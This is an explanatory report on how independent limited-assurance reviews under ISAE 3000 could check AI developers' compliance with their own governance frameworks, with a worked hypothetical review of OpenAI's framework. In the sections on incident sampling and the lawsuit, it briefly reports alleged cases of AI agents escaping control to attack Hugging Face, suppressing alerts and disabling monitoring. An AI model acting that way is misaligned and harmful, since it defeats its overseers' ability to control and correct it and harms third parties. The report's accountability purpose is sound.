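# Limited-assurance audits of AI governance frameworks: what they can and cannot establish

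## What a limited-assurance review is

A limited-assurance review is an examination of a company's claim by an independent practitioner who does less checking than a full audit requires. The practitioner gathers some evidence, follows up whatever looks wrong, and reports whether they found anything to suggest that the claim contains a material error, meaning one large or serious enough to change a reader's decision. Accountants do this kind of work on sustainability reports and on companies' statements that they have obeyed a law. They can also do it for AI companies. Many of the larger developers now publish a governance framework, which is a set of written rules for assessing the risks of their models, applying safeguards, making release decisions and assigning responsibility, and an outsider can check a developer's claim to have followed those rules.

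A practitioner who finds no problem in a limited-assurance review reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error. This is weaker than vouching that the claim is true, and how strongly it supports the claim depends on what the practitioner examined.

### What a governance framework contains

AI companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make stronger protections necessary, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Nine cover when or how often the company will run evaluations, which test how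 close a model is to a threshold. All twelve list safeguards for models in use, and eleven cover protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. Nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve address accountability, but METR counted stated intentions here, so a company could qualify by describing oversight it plans to set up.

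Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is one example. One of its thresholds is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such a model, the company lists automated filters on conversations, controls on who can bypass those filters, and payments to outsiders who find ways past them. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report with its evaluation results, safeguards and reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board learns of the decision afterwards. The board and a separate oversight trust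 have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much the same risk.

The second example is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Each has numbered tiers of capability except manipulation, which has none yet because OpenAI regards its approach there as exploratory. Before deploying a model, the company runs evaluations that indicate whether the model may have reached a new tier. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, the company holds the model back until it has added safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and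 OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its separate Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides.

Some of the text in these documents sets out recommendations or goals rather than commitments. Anthropic distinguishes its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow unilaterally, and describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. A reviewer has to separate such passages from the commitments before starting, because a company cannot breach a recommendation it never agreed to follow.

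### The parties and the claim

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the international rules for engagements on anything other than historical financial statements. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' later edition, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), keeps the definition of limited assurance unchanged. According to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*, a dedicated standard will replace ISAE 3000 for sustainability reports, but a reviewer of an AI framework works from ISAE 3000 itself. The IAASB (2026) has since added information gathering on other subject-specific engagements to its work plan but has not decided the next steps.

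Consulting and agreed-upon procedures engagements resemble assurance but are different services. In consulting, the practitioner advises the client for the client's own benefit. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner performs checks agreed with the client and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. An AI company could describe either one as an external review, so it helps to look for the name of the standard in the report.

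Every assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the developer, answers for what is being examined. The practitioner examines it. The intended users are the people who will act on the report, who might be regulators, customers, investors or the public. The developer often also measures its own compliance and hires the practitioner, which the IAASB permits. However, the developer cannot ordinarily be the only intended user, and the practitioner cannot be the responsible party or an intended user. The practitioner does not have to be an accountant. An AI safety organisation could do the job if it met requirements on ethics, independence and quality control at least as demanding as the accounting profession's. An accounting firm could also bring in technical experts, but it would remain solely responsible for the conclusion.

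The subject matter is the thing examined, such as a developer's compliance with its own framework over a year. The criteria are the benchmarks, in this case the rules in the framework. The developer compares its conduct with the rules and writes down the result, and this management assertion is what the practitioner then tests. An assertion might read: "From 8 July to 31 December 2026 we complied, in all material respects, with version 3.4 of our policy." (In the less common direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring as well.)

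The wording of that sentence largely determines what the review can establish. If the developer asserts only that it published its reports on time, a favourable conclusion covers only their timeliness. Where an engagement covers one part of a broader subject, the IAASB suggests that the practitioner consider whether that part meets readers' needs, and whether the company has more important activities with worse results that it is not reporting.

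### Which rules can serve as criteria

Before accepting the work, the practitioner has to judge whether the criteria are suitable. The IAASB lists five qualities:

- Relevance: the criteria produce information that helps readers make decisions.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
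- Neutrality: the resulting information is free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended readers can follow the result.

Readers also need access to the criteria, which is easy to provide when the developer has published its framework and harder when the working details are in internal documents.

AI frameworks are likely to have trouble meeting the reliability requirement. Two practitioners will agree on whether a company published a Risk Report within six months of the last one, but they may well disagree on whether it made a "strong argument" that its safeguards suffice, which is the standard Anthropic recommends for the industry. Anthropic acknowledges that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as suitable criteria, and criteria that are unsuitable for a full audit are also unsuitable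 for a limited review. The practitioner can confine the engagement to the rules that are precise enough. This is sensible, but it shifts reviews towards deadlines, sign-offs and publication duties, and away from the judgments that outsiders probably care about most.

Neutrality is a separate problem, because the developer writes the rules, reports on its own compliance and can change rules it finds inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. The next version of the policy extended the limit to six months. Anthropic had a fair reason, which was to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, but later reviewers would still measure the company against the easier rule. ISAE 3000 allows a company to write its own criteria unless they lead to a report that misleads its readers. However, the IAASB considers an engagement more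 likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users chose or helped choose the criteria.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

A full audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. Limited and reasonable assurance differ in how much engagement risk the practitioner accepts, meaning the risk of giving an inappropriate conclusion when the claim is materially wrong. This risk generally has three sources. The claim may be prone to error, the company's controls may fail to catch the error, and the practitioner's procedures may miss it. The practitioner directly influences only the last, by changing how much work they do.

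| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk | Acceptable in the circumstances, but higher than in a full audit | Acceptably low, though hardly ever zero |
| Typical procedures | More weight on questions to staff and broad comparisons of data; fewer items examined; little or no testing of controls | More items examined; more evidence from outside the company; tests of controls where the conclusion depends on them |
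| Wording of the conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company did not comply | "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects" |
| Cost | Lower, and readers may expect a quick and cheap review | Higher, because the practitioner does more work |

The difference in procedures affects the quality of the evidence as well as the amount. The IAASB generally ranks evidence from outside the company above evidence from inside it, direct observation above second-hand accounts, and documents above later recollection. A limited-assurance review can rest largely on the weaker kind in each pair. Examining fewer items also lowers the chance of finding a rare lapse.

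The definition does set a minimum, however. The practitioner must plan the work to reach "a level of assurance that is, in the practitioner's professional judgment, meaningful", which means it is likely to raise readers' confidence in the claim to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The IAASB places limited assurance anywhere from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, and accepts that practitioners cannot ordinarily put a number on it. Two limited-assurance reports with identical conclusions can therefore be based on very different amounts of work. Readers need to know what the practitioner did to judge how much the conclusion is worth, so the report must summarise the work, ordinarily in more detail than an audit report would, and state that the assurance is substantially lower than an audit would have given.

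It is debatable whether limited assurance can be meaningful for a frontier AI framework. The IAASB reasons that readers need more assurance when the consequences of a wrong conclusion are worse, and that in some cases only a full audit is enough. OpenAI's framework looks like such a case, since the harms it covers include single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. However, the conclusion concerns whether the company followed its rules, and a modest check on a claim that no outsider has examined before can still be useful. This argument seems good enough for a customer or researcher who wants to know whether the company does what it has published, but it is much weaker for a regulator who would rely on the report to allow a release.

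If a practitioner has agreed to a full audit, being unable to get the evidence for it is not an acceptable reason to switch to a limited review.

### When something looks suspicious

A limited-assurance review starts with light procedures. If something suggests that the claim may be materially wrong, the IAASB requires the practitioner to perform further procedures until they can either conclude that the matter is unlikely to make the claim materially wrong or determine that it does. Suppose a log shows that an evaluation was completed after the model's release. The practitioner might first ask staff for an explanation and then inspect the original test records. If the records are missing and nothing else settles the matter, the practitioner cannot get the evidence they need. This is called a scope limitation, and it affects the conclusion.

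One unexpected answer among many may not trigger this duty if the other evidence is sound. A passing result can still call for more work. The IAASB gives the example of a test that finds a 9% error rate when the criteria permit 10%. The practitioner must also ask the company about any known or suspected misstatements and obtain written confirmation that it has handed over all the relevant information it is aware of. This confirmation is never sufficient evidence by itself, but the practitioner may accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them. A limited review is therefore poorly suited to catching a company that sets out to deceive, unless the deception leaves a visible inconsistency.

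A limited review applies the same standard of materiality as a full audit, because materiality depends on what readers need. Anthropic's three-day delay in testing would probably not change anyone's decision. Anthropic also disclosed that the same internal review found some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. But readers rely on evaluation results to know whether a model is near a threshold, so a practitioner could reasonably treat weak testing as material even where late testing is not. Small lapses can also be material when taken together, and omitting something important counts as a misstatement.

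### Design and operation, date and period

A control can fail because it is badly designed, so that it would not work even if everyone followed it, or because staff do not follow it. Anthropic, for example, has a process through which employees can report suspected breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish. A reviewer assessing the design of this process would check whether a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer could reach someone independent of that officer. On paper it could, because staff have a choice of recipients, one of them an executive outside the officer's reporting line. A reviewer assessing operating effectiveness would check whether the company promptly investigated the reports employees filed during the year, and whether the board received its quarterly updates. The written procedure and an interview or two might be enough to assess the design, but assessing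 operating effectiveness requires records from across the year.

In a full audit, the practitioner must evaluate the design of the controls relevant to the company's claim and confirm that they exist by doing more than asking the staff responsible. The practitioner must also test whether the controls work when relying on them or when other evidence would not be enough. For a limited review, the IAASB requires only that the practitioner consider the process the company used to prepare its claim. A limited-assurance conclusion is therefore not, by default, evidence that the controls worked. It provides limited assurance of that if the company's claim is that the controls operated effectively and the practitioner gathered evidence on the point.

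A claim about a period, such as "the company followed these procedures throughout the year", is generally harder to support than a claim about a date, such as "on 31 December the company had these procedures in place". Periods are awkward for AI frameworks because the criteria can change partway through. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and lists three more versions by 26 May. Version 3.4 followed in July. A report on the whole of 2026 would have to make clear which version applied when. The conclusion does not extend beyond the period it covers. The practitioner considers relevant events up to the date of the report but gives no view on whether a process will keep working, and compliance can slip soon afterwards.

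### Qualified and adverse conclusions, and disclaimers

If the practitioner finds a material error, or cannot get evidence that could matter, the conclusion has to change. Its new form depends on the cause and on whether the effect is pervasive. An effect is pervasive when it is not confined to particular aspects of the claim, affects a substantial part of it, or is fundamental to a reader's understanding.

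Suppose a developer claims that it complied with its framework for a full year. If one of its risk reports came out two months late and the practitioner considers that material, they will likely give a qualified conclusion, stating that "except for" the late report, nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim was wrong. If executives approved several major releases without the risk assessments that the framework requires, the failure undermines the claim as a whole and calls for an adverse conclusion, in which the practitioner states that the claim is wrong. If the developer withholds its approval records, the practitioner may have to issue a disclaimer, giving no conclusion because there was too little evidence to support one. If the possible effect of the missing evidence is narrower, the practitioner gives a qualified conclusion instead.

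A limited review can report serious problems more directly than it reports a favourable result. The IAASB's model wording for an adverse conclusion is the same at both levels of assurance, and states flatly that the company's claim does not fairly present its compliance. A favourable conclusion from a limited review is phrased as a double negative. This difference makes sense because the practitioner has to keep investigating a suspicious matter until the evidence settles it.

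Two situations can still mislead an outsider. First, the practitioner may withdraw from the engagement where the law allows, and the public may then never learn that a review began. (If the company's proposed restrictions would clearly lead to a disclaimer, the practitioner should normally refuse the job at the outset.) Second, the developer may admit a breach in its own assertion. If the terms of the engagement specifically require a conclusion on the assertion, and the assertion describes the breach properly, the practitioner can give a clean conclusion, with a paragraph pointing to the admission, because the assertion is accurate. A reader who sees only that the review was "clean" would wrongly think there was no breach.

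### Why this is not a test of a model

A practitioner giving assurance on a governance framework checks whether the developer followed its own rules, and does not measure what the AI model can do. For example, the practitioner can check that the developer ran the required evaluations on time and that the right people had the results before they approved a release. A developer could follow every rule and still release a dangerous model because it set its thresholds too high or designed weak tests, or it could break several rules and release a harmless one. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, which will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

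The developer's own tests leave room for doubt even when staff carry them out perfectly. OpenAI says its routine evaluations measure proxies for risk, and it treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in use. A compliance review gives even less direct evidence about the model, because it checks whether the developer tested the model as the rules require.

ISAE 3000 is broad enough to let a practitioner review an assertion about the model itself, for example that it has not reached the second tier for biological weapons. The practitioner would need access to the model or to detailed test results, experts able to judge them, and criteria precise enough for two teams to reach the same answer. The criteria may be the hardest to supply, because OpenAI judges holistically, from all the available evidence, whether a model has crossed a threshold.

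## A worked example: reviewing OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

Suppose OpenAI hires a practitioner to give limited assurance that the company complied with its Frontier Governance Framework from 28 May to 31 December 2026. OpenAI published the framework on the first day of that period, and the commitments in this example come from it.

### Choosing the commitments

The practitioner would start with the scope. OpenAI applies the framework to covered models that it has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to models in internal use. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It is unclear whether the framework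 covers models at that stage. If OpenAI and the practitioner agree that it does not, a clean report will leave out the incident that many of its readers care about most, and the practitioner should say so near the top.

The practitioner next has to find statements that OpenAI could break. In its section on outside experts, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain" their input, so it could consult nobody all year and still comply. The practitioner would exclude this statement from the engagement and tell readers so. Five other commitments seem more promising at first.

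| Hypothetical assertion by OpenAI | Evidence to request | Limited review | Extra work in a full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We published every material update to the framework, with our reasons, within 30 days." | All saved versions of the framework; the changelog; board papers | Get a list of updates from the legal team and check the dates | Compare the saved versions to find updates missing from the list |
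| "At least every six months, we decided whether to update the Model Report for each of our most capable models." | The list of models; dated decisions with reasons | Check that a decision exists for each model and read the reasons | Test the reasons against evaluation results |
| "Before each deployment, we documented why the model's systemic risk was acceptable." | The justifications; Safety Advisory Group minutes; release sign-offs; evaluation logs | Read each justification, compare its date with the launch date and interview an approver | Trace the figures back to the evaluation logs; interview staff who disagreed |
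| "We triaged potential safety incidents as our response plan requires." | The plan; the incident log; alerts, staff reports and user complaints | Ask the response team how it works and check a few logged cases | Check a larger random sample; trace reports from outside into the log |
| "We used all the available evidence to judge whether each model had reached a new risk tier." | Evaluation results; reports from expert testers; minutes | Read the minutes and ask the people who decided what they considered | Have independent experts examine the same evidence |

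### What a clean result would mean

The changelog is the easiest of these to check, although the result depends heavily on the meaning of "material", which OpenAI does not define. A practitioner who relies on the company's own list of updates will miss a significant edit that the company classed as minor. Comparing the saved versions would catch it, and the document is only about twenty pages, so a sensible practitioner would do this even in a limited review. If the comparison found no problems, the practitioner could conclude that OpenAI appears to have published its material changes on time. If OpenAI made no changes, the report should say that it kept the commitment without having to do anything.

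OpenAI records its risk assessment of a model in a Model Report. The company promises to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it does not specify when the six months begin or which models count as most capable. The practitioner would have to agree both points with OpenAI before starting. OpenAI also lists three reasons for not updating a report: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The second reason depends on a plan that could be delayed. A limited review would probably accept a dated note that a successor was coming, while an auditor might ask whether it arrived. A clean result would show that OpenAI made its decisions on time, but not that the reports were still accurate.

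The practitioner can check every documented justification, even in a limited-assurance review, because OpenAI launched only a handful of frontier models in the period. OpenAI says each justification includes the foreseeable conditions under which it might stop holding, so a justification without any would be a clear lapse. The framework does not specify when OpenAI must write the justification, so the practitioner should insist on the word "before" in the assertion. A document written after the launch cannot have informed the decision.

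More records of this kind should exist by the end of the year. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. But it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, so a missing set of minutes would not prove a breach. A good practitioner would also ask for the file on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, since files on released models show only how the process works when a release is approved. If the practitioner found no problems in any of these records, readers would know that a written case for each release appears to have existed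 in time, but not whether the case was good.

The judgment about risk tiers is the hardest to review. OpenAI says it sets in advance the test scores that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold, so the practitioner can check whether those scores were set before the tests were run. But the final decision is a holistic judgment. Suppose a model scores above the line and the company decides that the test was flawed and the model is still in the lower tier. That decision might be sound, or the company might have made it because it was convenient. Independent experts could give their opinions, but they would have no rule to measure the decision against. The practitioner can report that a decision was made and list the documents the decision-makers had at the time. A clean result would mean little beyond that, so the practitioner should drop the commitment from the conclusion unless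 OpenAI rewrites it.

### Why vague commitments defeat a reviewer

A practitioner can find a breach only if the rule makes clear what would count as one. The most important commitment in OpenAI's framework is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but the framework does not state what level is acceptable. Any model OpenAI releases is, by definition, one whose risk it judged acceptable, so it is hard to see what evidence could show a breach, other than an internal document in which executives admit that the risk was too high.

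In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's older Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the rule, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and it explained this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI may well have intended this reading all along, but a practitioner would still have been in a difficult position, because the company clarified the rule in the same report that relied on the clarification. To avoid this, the practitioner should get the company's interpretation in writing at the start of the period,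 before anyone knows which reading will favor the company.

The problem is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic). A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

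Many of the study's criteria concern whether a practice appears in the document at all, so a score of 18% does not mean that a reviewer could check 18% of a company's commitments. The study predates OpenAI's May 2026 framework, so none of the scores apply to it. The most important finding for a reviewer is that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. The researchers suggest that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for letting outsiders hold them to account.

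Companies can fix much of this with better drafting. OpenAI could replace the promise of a holistic judgment with a commitment such as "Before each launch, the Safety Advisory Group records the model's tier in every category, the tests it relied on, and any member's disagreement." The group would keep the same discretion, and the practitioner would have records to check.

### How many decisions to check

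Unlike the other commitments, incident triage could involve hundreds or thousands of small decisions. The practitioner cannot read them all, so the result depends on how many they check.

Suppose that 5% of the decisions in a long log broke the rules. A single decision picked at random then has a 95% chance of being fine. The chance that ten random picks are all fine is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%, so the practitioner has only about a 40% chance of finding even one breach. With 60 picks the chance rises to about 95%. In general, if a share *p* of the decisions broke the rules, *n* random checks find at least one breach with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. (This assumes that the log is much longer than the sample.)

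| Share of decisions that broke the rules | 10 checks | 25 checks | 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | More than 99% | Almost 100% |

By the same arithmetic, a small sample with no errors is weak evidence. If about 26% of the decisions were wrong, ten random checks would still find no errors 5% of the time. After ten clean results, a practitioner can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 26%. After sixty, that limit falls to about 5%.

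Vague rules make breaches harder to detect. If the response plan is so loosely worded that the practitioner recognises only half of the breaches they examine, the detectable error rate drops from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of detecting at least one breach in 60 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

ISAE 3000 does not fix a sample size, an error rate or a level of confidence, so the practitioner decides how many checks to make. The practitioner may also find more problems for the same effort by choosing which incidents to check instead of sampling at random, though the formula does not apply to such a selection. For example, they could check every incident that staff graded just below the level at which OpenAI would have to report it to the authorities, since that is where staff are most likely to make a mistake or be tempted to grade too low.

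No sample, however large, can find decisions that nobody logged. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the California Attorney General says that, by OpenAI's account, the company realised it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. A practitioner who sampled the incident log during those days would have found no trace of the attack. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI also said agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI expects to detect some incidents through automated monitoring, so a failure there could keep an incident out of the log.

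To test whether a log is complete, the practitioner has to start from records outside it. They could take a batch of user complaints, staff reports and letters from other companies and check whether each one led to an entry. They could also compare the log with OpenAI's statement to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* that these are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. If the log had only 50 entries for the same period and kind of event, the practitioner would want to know why.

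### Internal audit as a source of evidence

An outside practitioner with a small budget could do more by using checks that people inside the company have already done. Many large companies have an internal audit function, a team that examines how well the company governs itself and controls its risks, and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should consider one. The main advantage of internal auditors is that they can in principle see everything and work throughout the year, while an outsider usually arrives near the end of it.

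Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and incident response) and of governance. They expect findings about a model to go out of date fastest, because new ways of getting past its safeguards keep appearing, and findings about governance to last longest. They divide the information auditors need into four kinds: structural documents such as policies, procedural documents such as internal reports, operational evidence such as interviews and incident records, and technical evidence such as evaluation logs and code. In the hypothetical review of OpenAI, the limited procedures draw mostly on documents and interviews, while technical evidence is used mainly in the full audit. Technical evidence is the most sensitive kind to share with an outsider, a difficulty an internal team would not face in examining it.

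Suppose internal auditors had checked 60 triage decisions during the year. The practitioner could repeat ten of those checks and, if the results matched, rely to some extent on the other 50. ISAE 3000 permits this once the practitioner has assessed how objective, competent and systematic the internal auditors are.

OpenAI may not have a team that could play this role. Its framework provides for "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" but does not describe an internal audit function. Seven of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored zero on internal audit. Legal reviews are useful but probably weaker evidence than internal audit work, because part of a legal team's job is to defend the company. OpenAI might also withhold them as legally privileged, in which case the practitioner would have to find the same facts elsewhere or report a scope limitation.

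### Writing the conclusion

If the four remaining commitments came back clean, the practitioner might write:

> Based on the procedures we performed and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that OpenAI did not comply, in all material respects, with the four commitments listed in its statement of compliance from 28 May to 31 December 2026.

The reference to four commitments matters because writing that OpenAI "complied with its Frontier Governance Framework" would be misleading. The practitioner tested only part of the framework and left out the decision about risk tiers, which is central to it. The report should list what it omits and why. It should also give the number of triage decisions the practitioner checked, since a reader cannot otherwise tell a sample of 10 from a sample of 60.

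### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor could reach a clean conclusion on every line of the framework without establishing whether the framework is any good. For example, OpenAI has not set a risk tier for manipulation, so an auditor could not find that it had misapplied one. OpenAI also describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement.

A practitioner who wanted to assess adequacy would need criteria from outside the company. One candidate is the set of 65 criteria used by Stelling and colleagues, who acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgment and that what a company writes may not reflect what it does. Their study assesses only the document, whereas the hypothetical review takes the document as given and assesses the company's conduct, so a company could do well on one and badly on the other.

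OpenAI plans to consider adequacy itself. It promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months from the dates the California and EU rules took effect. The California rules took effect at the start of 2026, so an assessment falls due around the end of the hypothetical review. The practitioner could confirm that the assessment took place and read the result, but the opinion in it would still be OpenAI's.

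The two goals are in some tension. If regulators or reviewers penalise a company for breaking its own rules and nobody examines the rules, the company has a reason to write loose ones, which are easier to comply with. A vague framework would earn the same clean conclusion as a demanding one if a careless practitioner accepted it as criteria.

### The Midas Project's allegation

An accusation from September 2026 shows how this method would work on a real dispute. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported an analysis by the Midas Project alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. SB 53 is the California law that requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, above all for loss of control. Its system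 cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that come out with each model, gave no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and placed GPT-6 Astra in the highest category for cyber risk.

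A practitioner would first establish what OpenAI had promised. The framework commits the company to less than Forlini describes, which is giving each new model a tier from one to three in all four categories. It has no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI says it uses tiers to estimate risk "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI also promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch, but no sentence in the framework plainly commits it to publishing a tier. Failing to publish tiers therefore does not by itself prove a breach.

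Other passages are firmer. OpenAI says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did those things for GPT-6 Astra, it should have published some details, and it arguably did so under another name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long chapters on alignment and on how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, with a section on evading monitors and outside tests by Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. This evidence is relevant because the framework includes the ability to evade monitoring in its description of the second tier for loss of control, but readers would have to work out the model's tier themselves.

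The Midas Project's complaint therefore looks more serious for loss of control than for cyber risk. The gap on cyber risk seems to be mostly one of labelling, because OpenAI published a clear determination under its older system and could have added the matching tier in a line. But the Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control category, so OpenAI cannot answer that part of the complaint by pointing to its assessments under that document. OpenAI's reply is also hard to reconcile with the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI states is its framework for the purposes of the California law, rather than the Preparedness Framework.

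Whether OpenAI kept its word depends largely on records that outsiders cannot see. The practitioner would ask for the documented justification for releasing GPT-6 Astra and the related Safety Advisory Group minutes, and look for any estimate of the loss-of-control risk and any review of the tiers. If the records contained both, only the argument about "details" would remain, and the practitioner might reasonably call the wording too vague to support a finding either way. If they contained neither, the problem would be much more serious than a missing label. Even a limited review could answer this sort of question, provided that OpenAI's assertion covered it.

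OpenAI's reporting has kept to the older system since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses capabilities in three categories from the Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI determined that both new models met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that GPT-6.2 Astra met the "High" threshold for self-improvement, according to the card as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newer framework treats self-improvement as one source of loss of control, so the two categories overlap, but the card still uses the Preparedness Framework's terms.

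California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is unlikely to settle the matter soon. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's heading does not cite SB 53. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, but the case centres on the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents rather than missing risk tiers. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A practitioner who got a similar response to a request for the GPT-6 Astra minutes could not give a clean conclusion on that release.

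## Limited-assurance reports that companies have published on AI governance

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a limited-assurance report on its governance framework. Such reports may exist privately, because a company can commission one and show it only to its board or customers. The nearest public equivalents are large companies' sustainability reports, which often carry limited assurance and sometimes mention how the company governs AI.

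### Why framework reviews are missing

Some firms are willing to do this work, despite the lack of published reports. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* offers formal assurance over the governance, oversight and operation of a client's AI systems, under the standards of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. One product, the AI Risk Report, covers how the client develops and deploys its models, as well as governance, security and privacy. A customer who receives such a report should check which level of assurance it gives and also what it covers, since a bank's controls over its chatbot are very different from a frontier developer's rules for releasing a model.

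People in the field disagree about what is holding AI audits back. According to Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models*, many people believe that these audits lack a clear standard, and some auditors hesitate to take them on for that reason. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that ISAE 3000 already settles how to plan the work, stay independent and report, and that the field keeps trying to reinvent it. Brown thinks the field lacks suitable criteria instead. Brown writes for BABL AI, which audits AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the argument explains much of the difficulty.

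Recognised bodies issue established criteria, such as the international standards for sustainability reports, and practitioners can presume that these are suitable. When criteria are specifically developed for one engagement, as most criteria for AI are, the practitioner has to judge their suitability. Thousands of companies use the same rules for their emissions reports, but an accountant who reviews OpenAI's framework starts from rules that OpenAI wrote for itself.

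However, a shortage of criteria can't be the whole explanation. Brown focuses mainly on claims about how an AI system behaves, such as whether a hiring tool is fair. These are hard to review partly because the system can give a different answer each time, and nobody has settled how many answers make a sufficient sample. Checking whether a developer published its changelog on time doesn't involve this problem. Brown also reports that the largest accounting firms coped with the procedural parts of the EU's audits of online platforms, but that the field struggled with the technical parts. A limited review of the clearer commitments in an AI framework therefore looks feasible today.

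Weak demand is probably just as important. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* examines why companies seldom buy independent assurance, and the organisation notes that assurers often struggle to get access to the systems and documents they need. A developer that volunteers for a review also risks more than it stands to gain, because a clean report would earn it only a little credit and a qualified one would give critics and opposing lawyers something to quote.

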